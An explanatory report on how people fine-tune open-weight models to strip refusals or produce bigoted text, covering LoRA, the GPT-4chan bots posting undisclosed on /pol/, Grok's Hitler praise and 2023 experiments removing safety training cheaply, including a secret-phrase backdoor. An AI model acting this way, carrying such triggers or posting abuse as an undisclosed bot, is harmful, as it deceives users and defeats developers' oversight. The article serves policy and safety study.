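# Community Fine-Tuning of Open-Weight AI Models to Produce Harmful Content

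## What open weights are and how people change them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such models. Other people then adapt them, for example to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and many share their versions on public sites. Some people adapt them for harm by removing a model's tendency to refuse certain requests, training it to write racist or sexist text, or training an image model to make degrading pictures of real people. Whether governments should restrict the release of weights because of this depends on how such changes work, how common they are, and how much harm they add to what people could already do.

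### Open and closed models

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of multiplication by the weights, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Whatever the model learned in training is stored in the weights. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and they fit in a file of about 61 gibibytes. Anyone with that file and a big enough computer can run the model without anything more from OpenAI.

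With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Users send text and get text back, so the developer can inspect what passes through. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A developer can also change a closed model for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

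Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them, or make anyone install a corrected version. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Shipping a filter alongside the weights does not help much, because whoever runs the model can leave it switched off.

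Takedowns still reduce access to these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a host such as Hugging Face removes a model, many casual users will not find another copy. A motivated person will still find one if anyone saved the file or uploaded it elsewhere.

There are also degrees of openness between fully closed and fully open models, which Bengio and colleagues describe. Some developers offer only an app. Others let programmers send requests through an interface, and some of those also let customers fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. The most open developers publish their training data and code along with the weights, which is what "open source" ought to mean, but most models that the press calls open source are only open-weight.

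People can also damage a closed model's safety training if its developer sells fine-tuning, which matters for any argument about regulation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that did this to both Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concludes that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. The paper is right about the weakness, but it overlooks that a company selling fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer uploads and delete the resulting model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which cites similar attacks on closed models, adds that removing protections is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can undo it.

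### Where refusals come from

Training begins with a base model, which only predicts text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. It has not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse requests.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, from the base model to a finished assistant. The base model first learns from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code, then from 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and programming, and then from long documents. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it sees two answers to the same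 request and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, many of which a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine.

Models learn to refuse almost entirely in the last days of training, called post-training, and from a small part of the data used then. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. About one in 190 of the fine-tuning examples (10,957) come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset that teaches models when to decline. OpenAI also taught the gpt-oss models to refuse during post-training. It had already filtered hazardous biological material out of the earlier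 training text, so that the models could not reveal facts they had never learned, whereas a model that has the knowledge but refuses could usually still answer.

So a person who wants a model without refusals may not have to remove anything, because many developers publish the base model alongside the finished one. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the two versions for six base models from four developers. For three of the six, the developers had also released a copy after each stage of post-training. But Alibaba released no base version of Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues mention. Base and finished models are also not entirely distinct, since the Olmo team deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later base training.

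### Fine-tuning, LoRA, merging and compression

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form the objective is the same one that produced the base model. Each example has a context x and a target text y, and training adjusts the weights to make this sum, taken over every token of every target, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

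Here P is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the context and the part of the target before it. A token given a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6 to the sum, while one given a probability of 1 in 2 adds about 0.7. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the total, changes them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch. The formula doesn't measure whether the target is kind, true or legal, so the same process shifts the model toward polite refusals or insults, depending on which it is trained on.

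Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and the result is a second file as big as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on beside them. For one matrix of weights W, the new matrix is

W' = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be summed, but it has far fewer free numbers in it. The narrow dimension is the rank. B starts out filled with zeros, which means that the modified model begins as an exact match of the original and departs from it only as training goes on.

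*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an add-on of rank 8. W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters. B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096) have 32,768 each, so the add-on has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of the original. However, BA can alter the matrix in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

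"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" describes a GPT-3 set-up in which the file stored for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would then need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Anyone policing modified models may therefore be looking for a harmful change in a file that takes seconds to upload and contains none of the original developer's weights. The file does nothing until a user combines it with the model it was made for, which the user can download separately from a reputable page.

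Descriptions of shared models also often mention merging and compression. Merging combines weights from different sources into one model, either by permanently building a LoRA add-on into the original or by blending two or more models of the same design, for instance by averaging their weights. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory but loses some accuracy.

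Developers merge and compress models for ordinary reasons. The Olmo team merged the results of parallel training runs, and OpenAI stored most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the smaller model run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, its 20.9 billion parameters would take up about 42 gigabytes. People who distribute altered models use the same methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes how modifiers merge a model that has lost its safety training into others, and how compressed versions in file formats made for home computers let people run such models without special equipment.

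### Three kinds of change

"Uncensored", "toxic" and "unsafe" refer to at least three different properties of a model, though people often treat them as one. Evidence about one property is weak evidence about the others.

The first change is refusal removal. An instruction-tuned model might give a user a bread recipe but refuse to write a racist pamphlet. After refusal removal, it gives the same recipe and also writes the pamphlet. The result is usually called an uncensored model. Modifiers make one by fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant always complies, or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. Either way, the user still has to ask for the harmful content. Researchers measure this change with a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out.

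Refusals are probably easy to remove because safety training changes so little in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. If that holds for safety training, a model that refuses a harmful request still has the ability to fulfill it, and the person modifying the model is only removing the wrapper.

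A modifier can also teach a model a new disposition. Fine-tuning on a large body of bigoted text makes a model likely to produce such text in response to almost any prompt, even a harmless one. The best-known case is GPT-4chan, which its maker trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. A compliance rate doesn't capture this behavior, because it can occur without a harmful request. The better measure is the toxicity rate on innocent prompts, which is the share of a model's outputs that a classifier (a separate program that sorts text) marks as hateful or abusive. The people at risk also differ. An uncensored model mostly gives willing users what they wanted, while a model with a bigoted disposition can insult users who didn't want abuse, or post abuse at strangers if someone connects it to a social media account.

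The remaining kind is accidental. A company tunes a model on its own harmless documents, and the model then refuses less than it did, probably without the company noticing. *MAIAM* credits Qi and colleagues with showing that even benign data can degrade safety training, and Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that bring out harmful behaviour. The formula above suggests why. Training rewards the model only for predicting the new examples, so if none of them contain refusals, nothing in the training preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse. Because no one intends harm in these cases, a law that punishes intent would not cover them.

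These categories can overlap. A model that has learned to imitate a racist forum has likely lost some of its refusals too, and an uncensored model will write as a bigot if its operator instructs it to. The distinction still affects how to interpret the evidence. A count of uncensored models on a public site does not measure how many are bigoted, since many people who download them may want fiction, frank medical answers or fewer lectures. Similarly, an experiment in which a model wrote hateful text on request does not show that it would do so unprompted.

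Jailbreaking is not one of the three. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, often through role-play or an unusual language or code. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user who starts a new conversation gets the same refusals as before. Jailbreaks also work on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can respond by patching the model. An uncensored model complies without a jailbreak, and whoever made it can share it in that state.

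### Biased, hateful, offensive and illegal content

The word "harmful" covers several sorts of output as well, and both tests and laws treat them differently.

Biased content treats or portrays groups of people differently without good reason, and it can be entirely polite. For example, a model is biased if it ranks equally qualified job applicants lower when they have foreign-sounding names. A reader would see nothing wrong in any single answer, so testers have to compare many answers to prompts that differ only in the group of people involved.

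Hateful content attacks or degrades people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. A single output is usually enough to judge whether a model is producing it, although context matters because a history lesson may quote the same sentence that a propagandist writes.

Offensive content is broader and vaguer than hate speech. It includes swearing, crude jokes and sexual material that many people find distasteful, whether or not it is aimed at any group. Automatic classifiers often confuse it with hate speech, so a model that merely swears a lot can have a high toxicity rate.

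Illegal content is whatever local law forbids, and it overlaps with the other categories. Sexual abuse imagery of children is a crime almost everywhere, and more and more countries punish making or sharing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. German criminal law punishes incitement to hatred and Holocaust denial, while the United States Constitution protects most hateful speech unless it amounts to something like a true threat or incitement to imminent violence. The same text from a modified model can therefore be a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States. An employer who relies on the polite but biased model above may also be breaking discrimination law, even if the model never produces an offensive word.

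Developers draw some of these distinctions in their own tests. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports on "Disallowed Content" and "Fairness and Bias" in separate sections, and a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the other. A model can refuse every request for a slur and still favour one group of applicants, and someone who removes the refusals may leave that bias unchanged.

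## Case reports of models trained to produce bigoted text

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who makes YouTube videos about AI, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained to write like the users of a notoriously racist message board. It remains the best-documented case of someone training a model to produce bigoted text, because Kilcher worked in public and hundreds of other researchers then argued about what he had done. Most later cases are less clear. Reporters often write that a company or an extremist group "trained" a chatbot to hate, when all anyone knows is that the chatbot produced hateful text.

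### How Kilcher made GPT-4chan

4chan is a site of anonymous message boards. Its busiest board, /pol/ (short for "Politically Incorrect"), is full of racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. Academics collected three and a half years of these posts, from 2016 to 2019, into a free dataset for people who study such communities. The dataset contains more than 134.5 million posts, according to The Next Web, and 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022).

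Kilcher used this dataset to fine-tune GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. In the training formula given earlier, the thread so far would be the context x and the next post would be the target y. In his model card, *GPT-4chan*, published under the username ykilcher, he wrote that he trained the model for one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reviewed the messages on Kilcher's Discord server for an essay in The Gradient (2022) and reported that the project took Kilcher roughly three months.

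GPT-J was a base model, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove, and he did not need anyone's permission to fine-tune it. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out that he could not have built the same model on GPT-3, which was better known but closed, because OpenAI would have banned him for trying.

### The bots on /pol/

Kilcher then wrote a program that let the model post on /pol/ by itself. His first bot appeared with the flag of the Seychelles and posted so often, in so many threads, that users grew suspicious. Some took it for a bot and others for undercover government officials. The biggest clue was its many blank replies. People on /pol/ also post without text, but they usually attach an image, which the model could not do.

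Kilcher switched this bot off after 48 hours. Nine more bots had also been posting for the last 24 of those hours, and most users had not noticed them. He counted about 15,000 posts from the bots in that day, which he said was more than 10 per cent of all posts on the board. That is plausible, because The Next Web estimates that /pol/ gets around 150,000 posts a day. The bots' posts would be 10 per cent of a normal day's total, or 9 per cent if they came on top of the usual traffic. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and ran them for one more day, by the end of which they had made over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

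The number of those posts that were bigoted is much less certain. Cramer fed harmless tweets to the model's public demo four times and described the results in *Decision to Post*, a discussion she opened on Hugging Face as KCramer. One reply was a single racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She judged three of the four replies "off the rails" and reasoned that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic.

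Her test rightly measured what the model wrote when nobody had asked for abuse, but four trials are very few. A 95 per cent confidence interval for three out of four runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, which would mean anywhere from 6,000 to nearly 30,000 toxic posts. The bots were also replying to /pol/ threads rather than harmless tweets, which probably raised the true share of toxic posts. Kilcher told Vice that his bots had written "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan.

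### Release and removal

Kilcher published his video about the experiment on 3 June. At the same time, he released the trained model on Hugging Face, a website where anyone could try it. He also released the code for running the model on a server, but not the program that did the posting. In the model card, he warned that the model was very likely to produce racism, sexism, homophobia and antisemitism, and strongly advised against deploying it in the real world without strict limits.

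That same day Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian doctor and AI safety researcher, alerted Hugging Face to the model. The company first decided to keep it. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, explained in the discussion thread that staff had debated this at length and had set two conditions. Kilcher's model card and video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the demo on the model's page had to stay off to make the model harder to use.

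Commenters soon objected that the downloadable file was more dangerous than the demo. A visitor to the demo could generate one reply at a time, whereas someone with the file could produce and post thousands automatically, as Kilcher had just done. Hugging Face then rushed out a "gating" feature that makes users request access before downloading a model. Kilcher had contacted the company before his release, and an employee, Lewis Tunstall, later wrote that gating had not been ready and that Hugging Face should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Within days the company blocked all downloads of the model, indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The model's page stayed up, with a notice listing hate speech and harassment among the misuses.

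Accounts differ on how many times the model had been downloaded by then. Commenters on Hugging Face wrote of more than a thousand downloads while the file was still available, and The Next Web also gives over 1,000. Kurenkov, who wrote after the block, gives over 1,400. These figures are compatible if the lower ones are earlier. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* wrongly reports over 1,000 "users", because one person can download a file several times. Download counts also don't show why people wanted the file, although Kurenkov thought it clear that most of the downloaders were not academics.

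The counter also excluded copies made elsewhere. One user announced in the Hugging Face discussion that they had put the model on a public archive, and others shared links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. Kilcher's model card now mentions torrents and backups, with which he says he has no association. Hugging Face reacted within about four days, which made the model harder to find but did not remove the copies elsewhere.

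### The argument over GPT-4chan

Kilcher had trained the model, deployed it on unsuspecting people, and given it away. His critics mostly did not object to the training. Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". She objected to the bots because they amounted to an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them probably teenagers, on a site with known risks of radicalisation. She said no ethics board would have approved it. She proposed controlling access to the model as medical researchers do for sensitive data, by having applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement. After she spoke out, strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

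On 21 June, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich published a statement that had 360 signatures by 5 July. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that a researcher might reasonably train a model on toxic text, for instance to learn how to detect it. They condemned Kilcher for posting over 30,000 times, without identifying the author as a bot, on a board that they linked to white-supremacist violence. AI Business wrongly reported that the signatories were condemning the model's "creation". The signatories did not ask for any restriction on open weights. They included Yoshua Bengio, Kurenkov, and Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the dataset that Kilcher had used.

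Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called the letter "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against one independent researcher. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, raised the problem that the signatories, who mostly worked at universities and large companies, were appealing to the norms of an "AI community", but the model, dataset and tools were free to anyone. Kilcher did not belong to an institution that could have reviewed his plan, and he told Vice that he was a YouTuber playing a prank.

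In his main defence, he asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm from the model's availability that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He also argued that readers of /pol/ expect bots and foul language, that most websites require logins that would defeat his posting method, and that the model was hard to steer toward a chosen target. This defence is an early version of the marginal-risk argument, that a technology's risk should be measured by what it adds to what people could already do.

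The comparison with a list of swear words is weak, because Kilcher himself praised the model in his video for responding to context and discussing events coherently. The comparison with GPT-J is better, since GPT-J is a base model and would probably write a bigoted reply if someone showed it a bigoted thread. But Kilcher's model did this reliably, even from an innocent opening, and other people could use it without spending three months on it. Kurenkov made a similar point, that the release took care of the first several steps of building a hate-speech bot, which are not trivial for a programmer who knows nothing about AI.

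Other critics rejected the demand for an example of harm. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who writes for the Red Cross, was more worried about volume, since one person had produced 30,000 comments in a few days and a coordinated team could produce far more. Both arguments are reasons for caution about what might happen, and neither contradicts Kilcher's statement that nobody had documented an injury.

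Delangue's defence was narrower. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But he thought researchers could learn from the model, including about the parts of the web that already find their way into the training data of ordinary models. Kilcher's card suggests one such use. Give the same piece of text to GPT-4chan and to the original GPT-J, and compare the probabilities:

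score = log P(text | GPT-4chan) − log P(text | GPT-J)

A high score means the text is more typical of /pol/ than of the material GPT-J learned from, so it may be toxic. Kilcher called his first results with this method promising. The method requires access to the model, but the model doesn't have to be public. Kurenkov noted that Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the logs of the bots' conversations and could have shared the model the same way. Kurenkov also listed four earlier projects that had used hate-speech generators to improve detection, none of which released a model trained to generate hate speech.

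### The TruthfulQA result

GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to measure whether a model answers truthfully. Kilcher and Delangue both cited this surprising result in the model's favour, and in his video Kilcher called it more truthful "than any other GPT out there".

The questions target common misconceptions. A typical one asks what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options include common beliefs, and a model trained on web text will often choose them. Suppose each question had four options and only one was true. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, while a model that had learned the misconceptions might score 20. Anything that made this model lose some of what it had learned would move its score toward 25 and make it seem more honest.

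Kurenkov thinks this is most likely what happened. GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all scored below chance on the multiple-choice version, with GPT-4chan closest to chance. He predicted that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would raise its score even more. GPT-4chan also did better on the version in which models write their own answers. But that version counts any answer as truthful if it avoids asserting something false, so an irrelevant reply passes, and presumably so does one that only insults the questioner. The grader was a language model whose training data probably included few answers in the style of /pol/. The card also marks a difference as significant if it exceeds the standard errors, a looser criterion than most scientists would accept.

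Vee considers the result a legitimate contribution to research because a benchmark that ranks GPT-4chan above more careful models does not measure what its name suggests. That seems right, but it is less clear that Kilcher intended to criticise the benchmark from the start. The Next Web credits him with suggesting that the benchmark was at fault, and he told Vice that his evaluation had exposed weaknesses in current tests. Kurenkov, however, could not find him making that argument publicly and saw him citing the score as a point in the model's favour. Kilcher could have published the finding without running the bots or offering the model for download. For anyone who screens modified models, a good score on a general benchmark is very weak evidence of how a model treats people.

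### Gab's characters and Grok

Operators can also get bigoted text from a model without changing its weights. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, written instructions that the operator places before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. A system prompt can give a model a name, a personality and a list of opinions, and replacing the prompt removes them all.

The far-right social network Gab probably used this method for its chatbots. Its chief executive, Andrew Torba, had promised AI tools without Silicon Valley's filters, as Thalen's *'Based AI'* describes them, and Gab opened a platform for them in January 2024. The following month, WIRED counted 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, and found that several denied or questioned the Holocaust. When prompted, the default character, Arya, revealed its instructions, which told it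 to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged.

A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but other details in WIRED's report are consistent with Gab using prompts to create its characters. Gab also offered left-wing characters, some of which attacked Gab and called Torba a promoter of hate, and it let users create characters with any worldview. Both are easy to do by giving one model different prompts, and it would be strange to fine-tune a separate model for each of the 91 characters. WIRED could not establish which model Gab used, so Gab may have fine-tuned the underlying model as well.

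Later reports overlook this uncertainty. Daily Dot relayed a claim that Gab had "trained" its Hitler character to spread Holocaust denial. An article carried by Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, states that Gab's model learned from posts on Gab, but also that there is no public information about how it was trained or fine-tuned. Torba has his own reasons to promote the technology. In a 2025 email quoted by FCAS, he called Arya "our own model". When WIRED asked for evidence that the platform was gaining 100,000 users a week, he replied that the evidence was his own word as CEO.

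An episode with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted that email. In July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". A specialist told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that recent changes to the system prompt appeared to have encouraged it. Two months earlier Grok had denied the Holocaust and brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the same prompt. Grok was a closed model and no outsider had altered its weights, so a rule about releasing weights would not have prevented these incidents.

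### Later models built from open weights

The next well-known case after GPT-4chan involved LLaMA, a model that Meta announced in February 2023 and made available only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. Siegel (2023), in *'RedPilled AI'*, found users there sharing set-up guides and screenshots of the model producing antisemitic conspiracy theories. Users also made characters that mocked a Black woman and a young left-wing activist.

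Siegel treats these as modified models, but he acknowledges that nobody knew what weights or training the users had applied. Users created some of the characters on Character.AI, a closed service that lets people create personalities without access to the weights. The LLaMA screenshots do not prove modification either, because the leaked model was a base model and, like GPT-J, could have continued a bigoted opening without being modified. By 2024 WIRED was reporting simply that 4chan had "tweaked" LLaMA. In January 2024 GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism online, described a 4chan post explaining how to fine-tune a model without ethical restrictions. The post shows that some users wanted to make such a model, but not that anyone had done so.

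Another fringe site, 8kun, said it was training a chatbot on its users' posts, many of them racist and antisemitic. If so, it was changing the model's weights, much as Kilcher did. In 2024, WIRED looked at a public list of the chatbot's answers and found them practically incoherent. 8kun's owner said the chatbot needed more time.

The clearest successor to GPT-4chan is a pair of models by a hobbyist, v2ray. *GPT4chan Series Release* announces the two models, which were fine-tuned on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023. The smaller has 8 billion weights and started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the larger has 24 billion and started from a base model by the French company Mistral. v2ray released them as full models, as small LoRA-type add-ons and in compressed form. The fine-tuning certainly changed the weights, but it is less certain whether the models produce bigoted text, because v2ray left out /pol/,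 the board that made the original so offensive. v2ray also writes that for a long time after GPT-4chan nobody had made another serious fine-tune on 4chan data. This is one person's impression, though v2ray had an interest in finding such models.

### Extremist groups

Reports about organised extremists mostly describe people using models made by others. Rinaldo Nazzaro, the founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, recommended an "uncensored" model to his followers, according to 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*. He told them that the model was not a chatbot and could not hold a conversation, which suggests it was a base model. His posts got little engagement, and the reporters had seen no evidence of what his followers generated with the model, if anything.

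The model may not have needed any modification. 404 Media linked it to a company, apparently Mistral, whose earlier model had given instructions for ethnic cleansing. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* describes tests of Mistral's first public model. Using 178 questions, the safety researcher Paul Röttger and the reporters found that the model, as Mistral released it, readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing.

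One group seems to want to build its own Nazi language model. In February 2026, the analyst Sarah Womer described the project, which includes a game, may be funded with cryptocurrency, and is aimed at recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) calls it a warning sign but says it is at an early stage. The article mentions an automated account on X, but a system prompt would be enough to run one without fine-tuning, and the article gives no evidence that anyone has altered a model's weights.

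Commercial products can be just as hard to classify. When Euronews (2026) tested a chatbot called Uncensored AI, it made a series of false conspiracy claims, including that the European Union is a dictatorship. Removing a model's refusals, as the product's name suggests the company did, would not by itself make the model volunteer such opinions. Either the company added them through training or a system prompt, or the chatbot produced them in response to leading questions from the testers.

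Neves (2026), who tracks extremist groups for the research company Moonshot, finds in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that these groups have used AI mainly for translation, propaganda and, more recently, planning attacks. Islamic State supporters have asked each other for advice about "dark" language models, but extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI. Ordinary models can handle translation and much propaganda, which may be why so few groups have trained their own.

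### What case reports can and cannot establish

The single case of GPT-4chan is enough to prove that one person can use free materials to train an open-weight model to produce bigoted text, and that the host cannot reverse the release. The work has since become easier, because Kilcher had to distribute a complete model, while v2ray's add-ons let a user download only the changes to the original model.

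Cases like these cannot show how common such models are, however many are collected. Kilcher, Torba and v2ray all sought an audience, and researchers who monitor extremists find only what extremists post where the researchers can read it. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uses it privately will appear in neither group. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, likewise says that evidence of how people use altered models in general is anecdotal, because the models run on users' own computers. One of its anecdotes, which does not involve bigoted text, is about a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives.

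Public warnings tend to claim more than this evidence supports. In November 2026, a UN-backed group compared open-source AI to having a Nazi coach (Cedar News, *Open-source AI like 'a Nazi coach', UN-backed anti-terror group says*, 2026). A year earlier, GNET (2025) had found "scant evidence" that terrorist chatbots existed. The warning may still be correct, since a private model would leave few traces, but the known cases don't establish it.

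Harm to readers is harder still to demonstrate. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, wrote that GPT-4chan might have pushed somebody "over the edge", and Kilcher replied to such critics that nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt, but neither man could have known. WIRED mentions a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a chatbot encouraged him to kill the Queen, but that was a companion chatbot that nobody had trained on hateful text. Kilcher's logs contain /pol/ users' replies to his bots, but they don't show what those users came to believe, or what they would have believed after another day of reading posts by people.

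## Experiments that remove refusals, and safeguards built to resist them

Kilcher built GPT-4chan from a base model that had no refusals, so it doesn't show how hard they are to remove. In October 2023, three groups of researchers tested this on models whose developers had put a lot of work into safety training, and all three removed most of the refusals quickly and cheaply. Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive this kind of change. They have had little success so far in preserving refusals, and more in limiting dangerous technical knowledge.

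### Three experiments from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues studied Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The compliance rates below include only replies graded 5.

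Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 50 examples raised it to about 80 per cent. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests more generally.

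OpenAI screened its customers' training data, but this did not stop any of this fine-tuning. The researchers then wrote ten more examples that contained nothing offensive and only taught the model to obey. Fine-tuning on these raised compliance to as much as 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama 2. None of the screening tools they tried flagged the examples, so a company that sells fine-tuning may find nothing wrong when it inspects what customers upload.

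OpenAI can also test the finished model, but Qi and colleagues found a way around that too. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with only 4.2 per cent of ordinary harmful requests, but with 63.3 per cent when the requests included a secret phrase. Adding safety examples to the customer's data worked better. A model trained on 100 safety examples alongside 100 harmful ones complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 91.8 per cent without the safety examples. OpenAI could add such examples to every customer's data, but nobody can force a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home to include them.

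The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. The starting rates vary because each test used a different system prompt. Training on Dolly raised the rates slightly less. These increases are much smaller than those from training on harmful examples, but they occurred with harmless data and the recommended procedure.

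In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations to answer harmful requests, using 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested the models with 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three topics absent from the training examples. The original models had answered between 0 and 25.5 per cent of such questions, and the modified ones answered at least 98 per cent. Fifty harmful examples were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer 93 per cent, although Meta had trained it on about 100,000 safety examples.

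The training examples were all single questions in English, but the modified Llama 2 also kept complying in longer conversations and in other languages. It answered 98.5 per cent of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French, up from less than 20 per cent in both. Its toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, rose thirtyfold, though this may partly reflect a very low starting point.

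Both groups had worked with fairly small models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that safety training could also be removed from a much larger one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. With LoRA and compressed weights, the researchers needed only one processor and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples.

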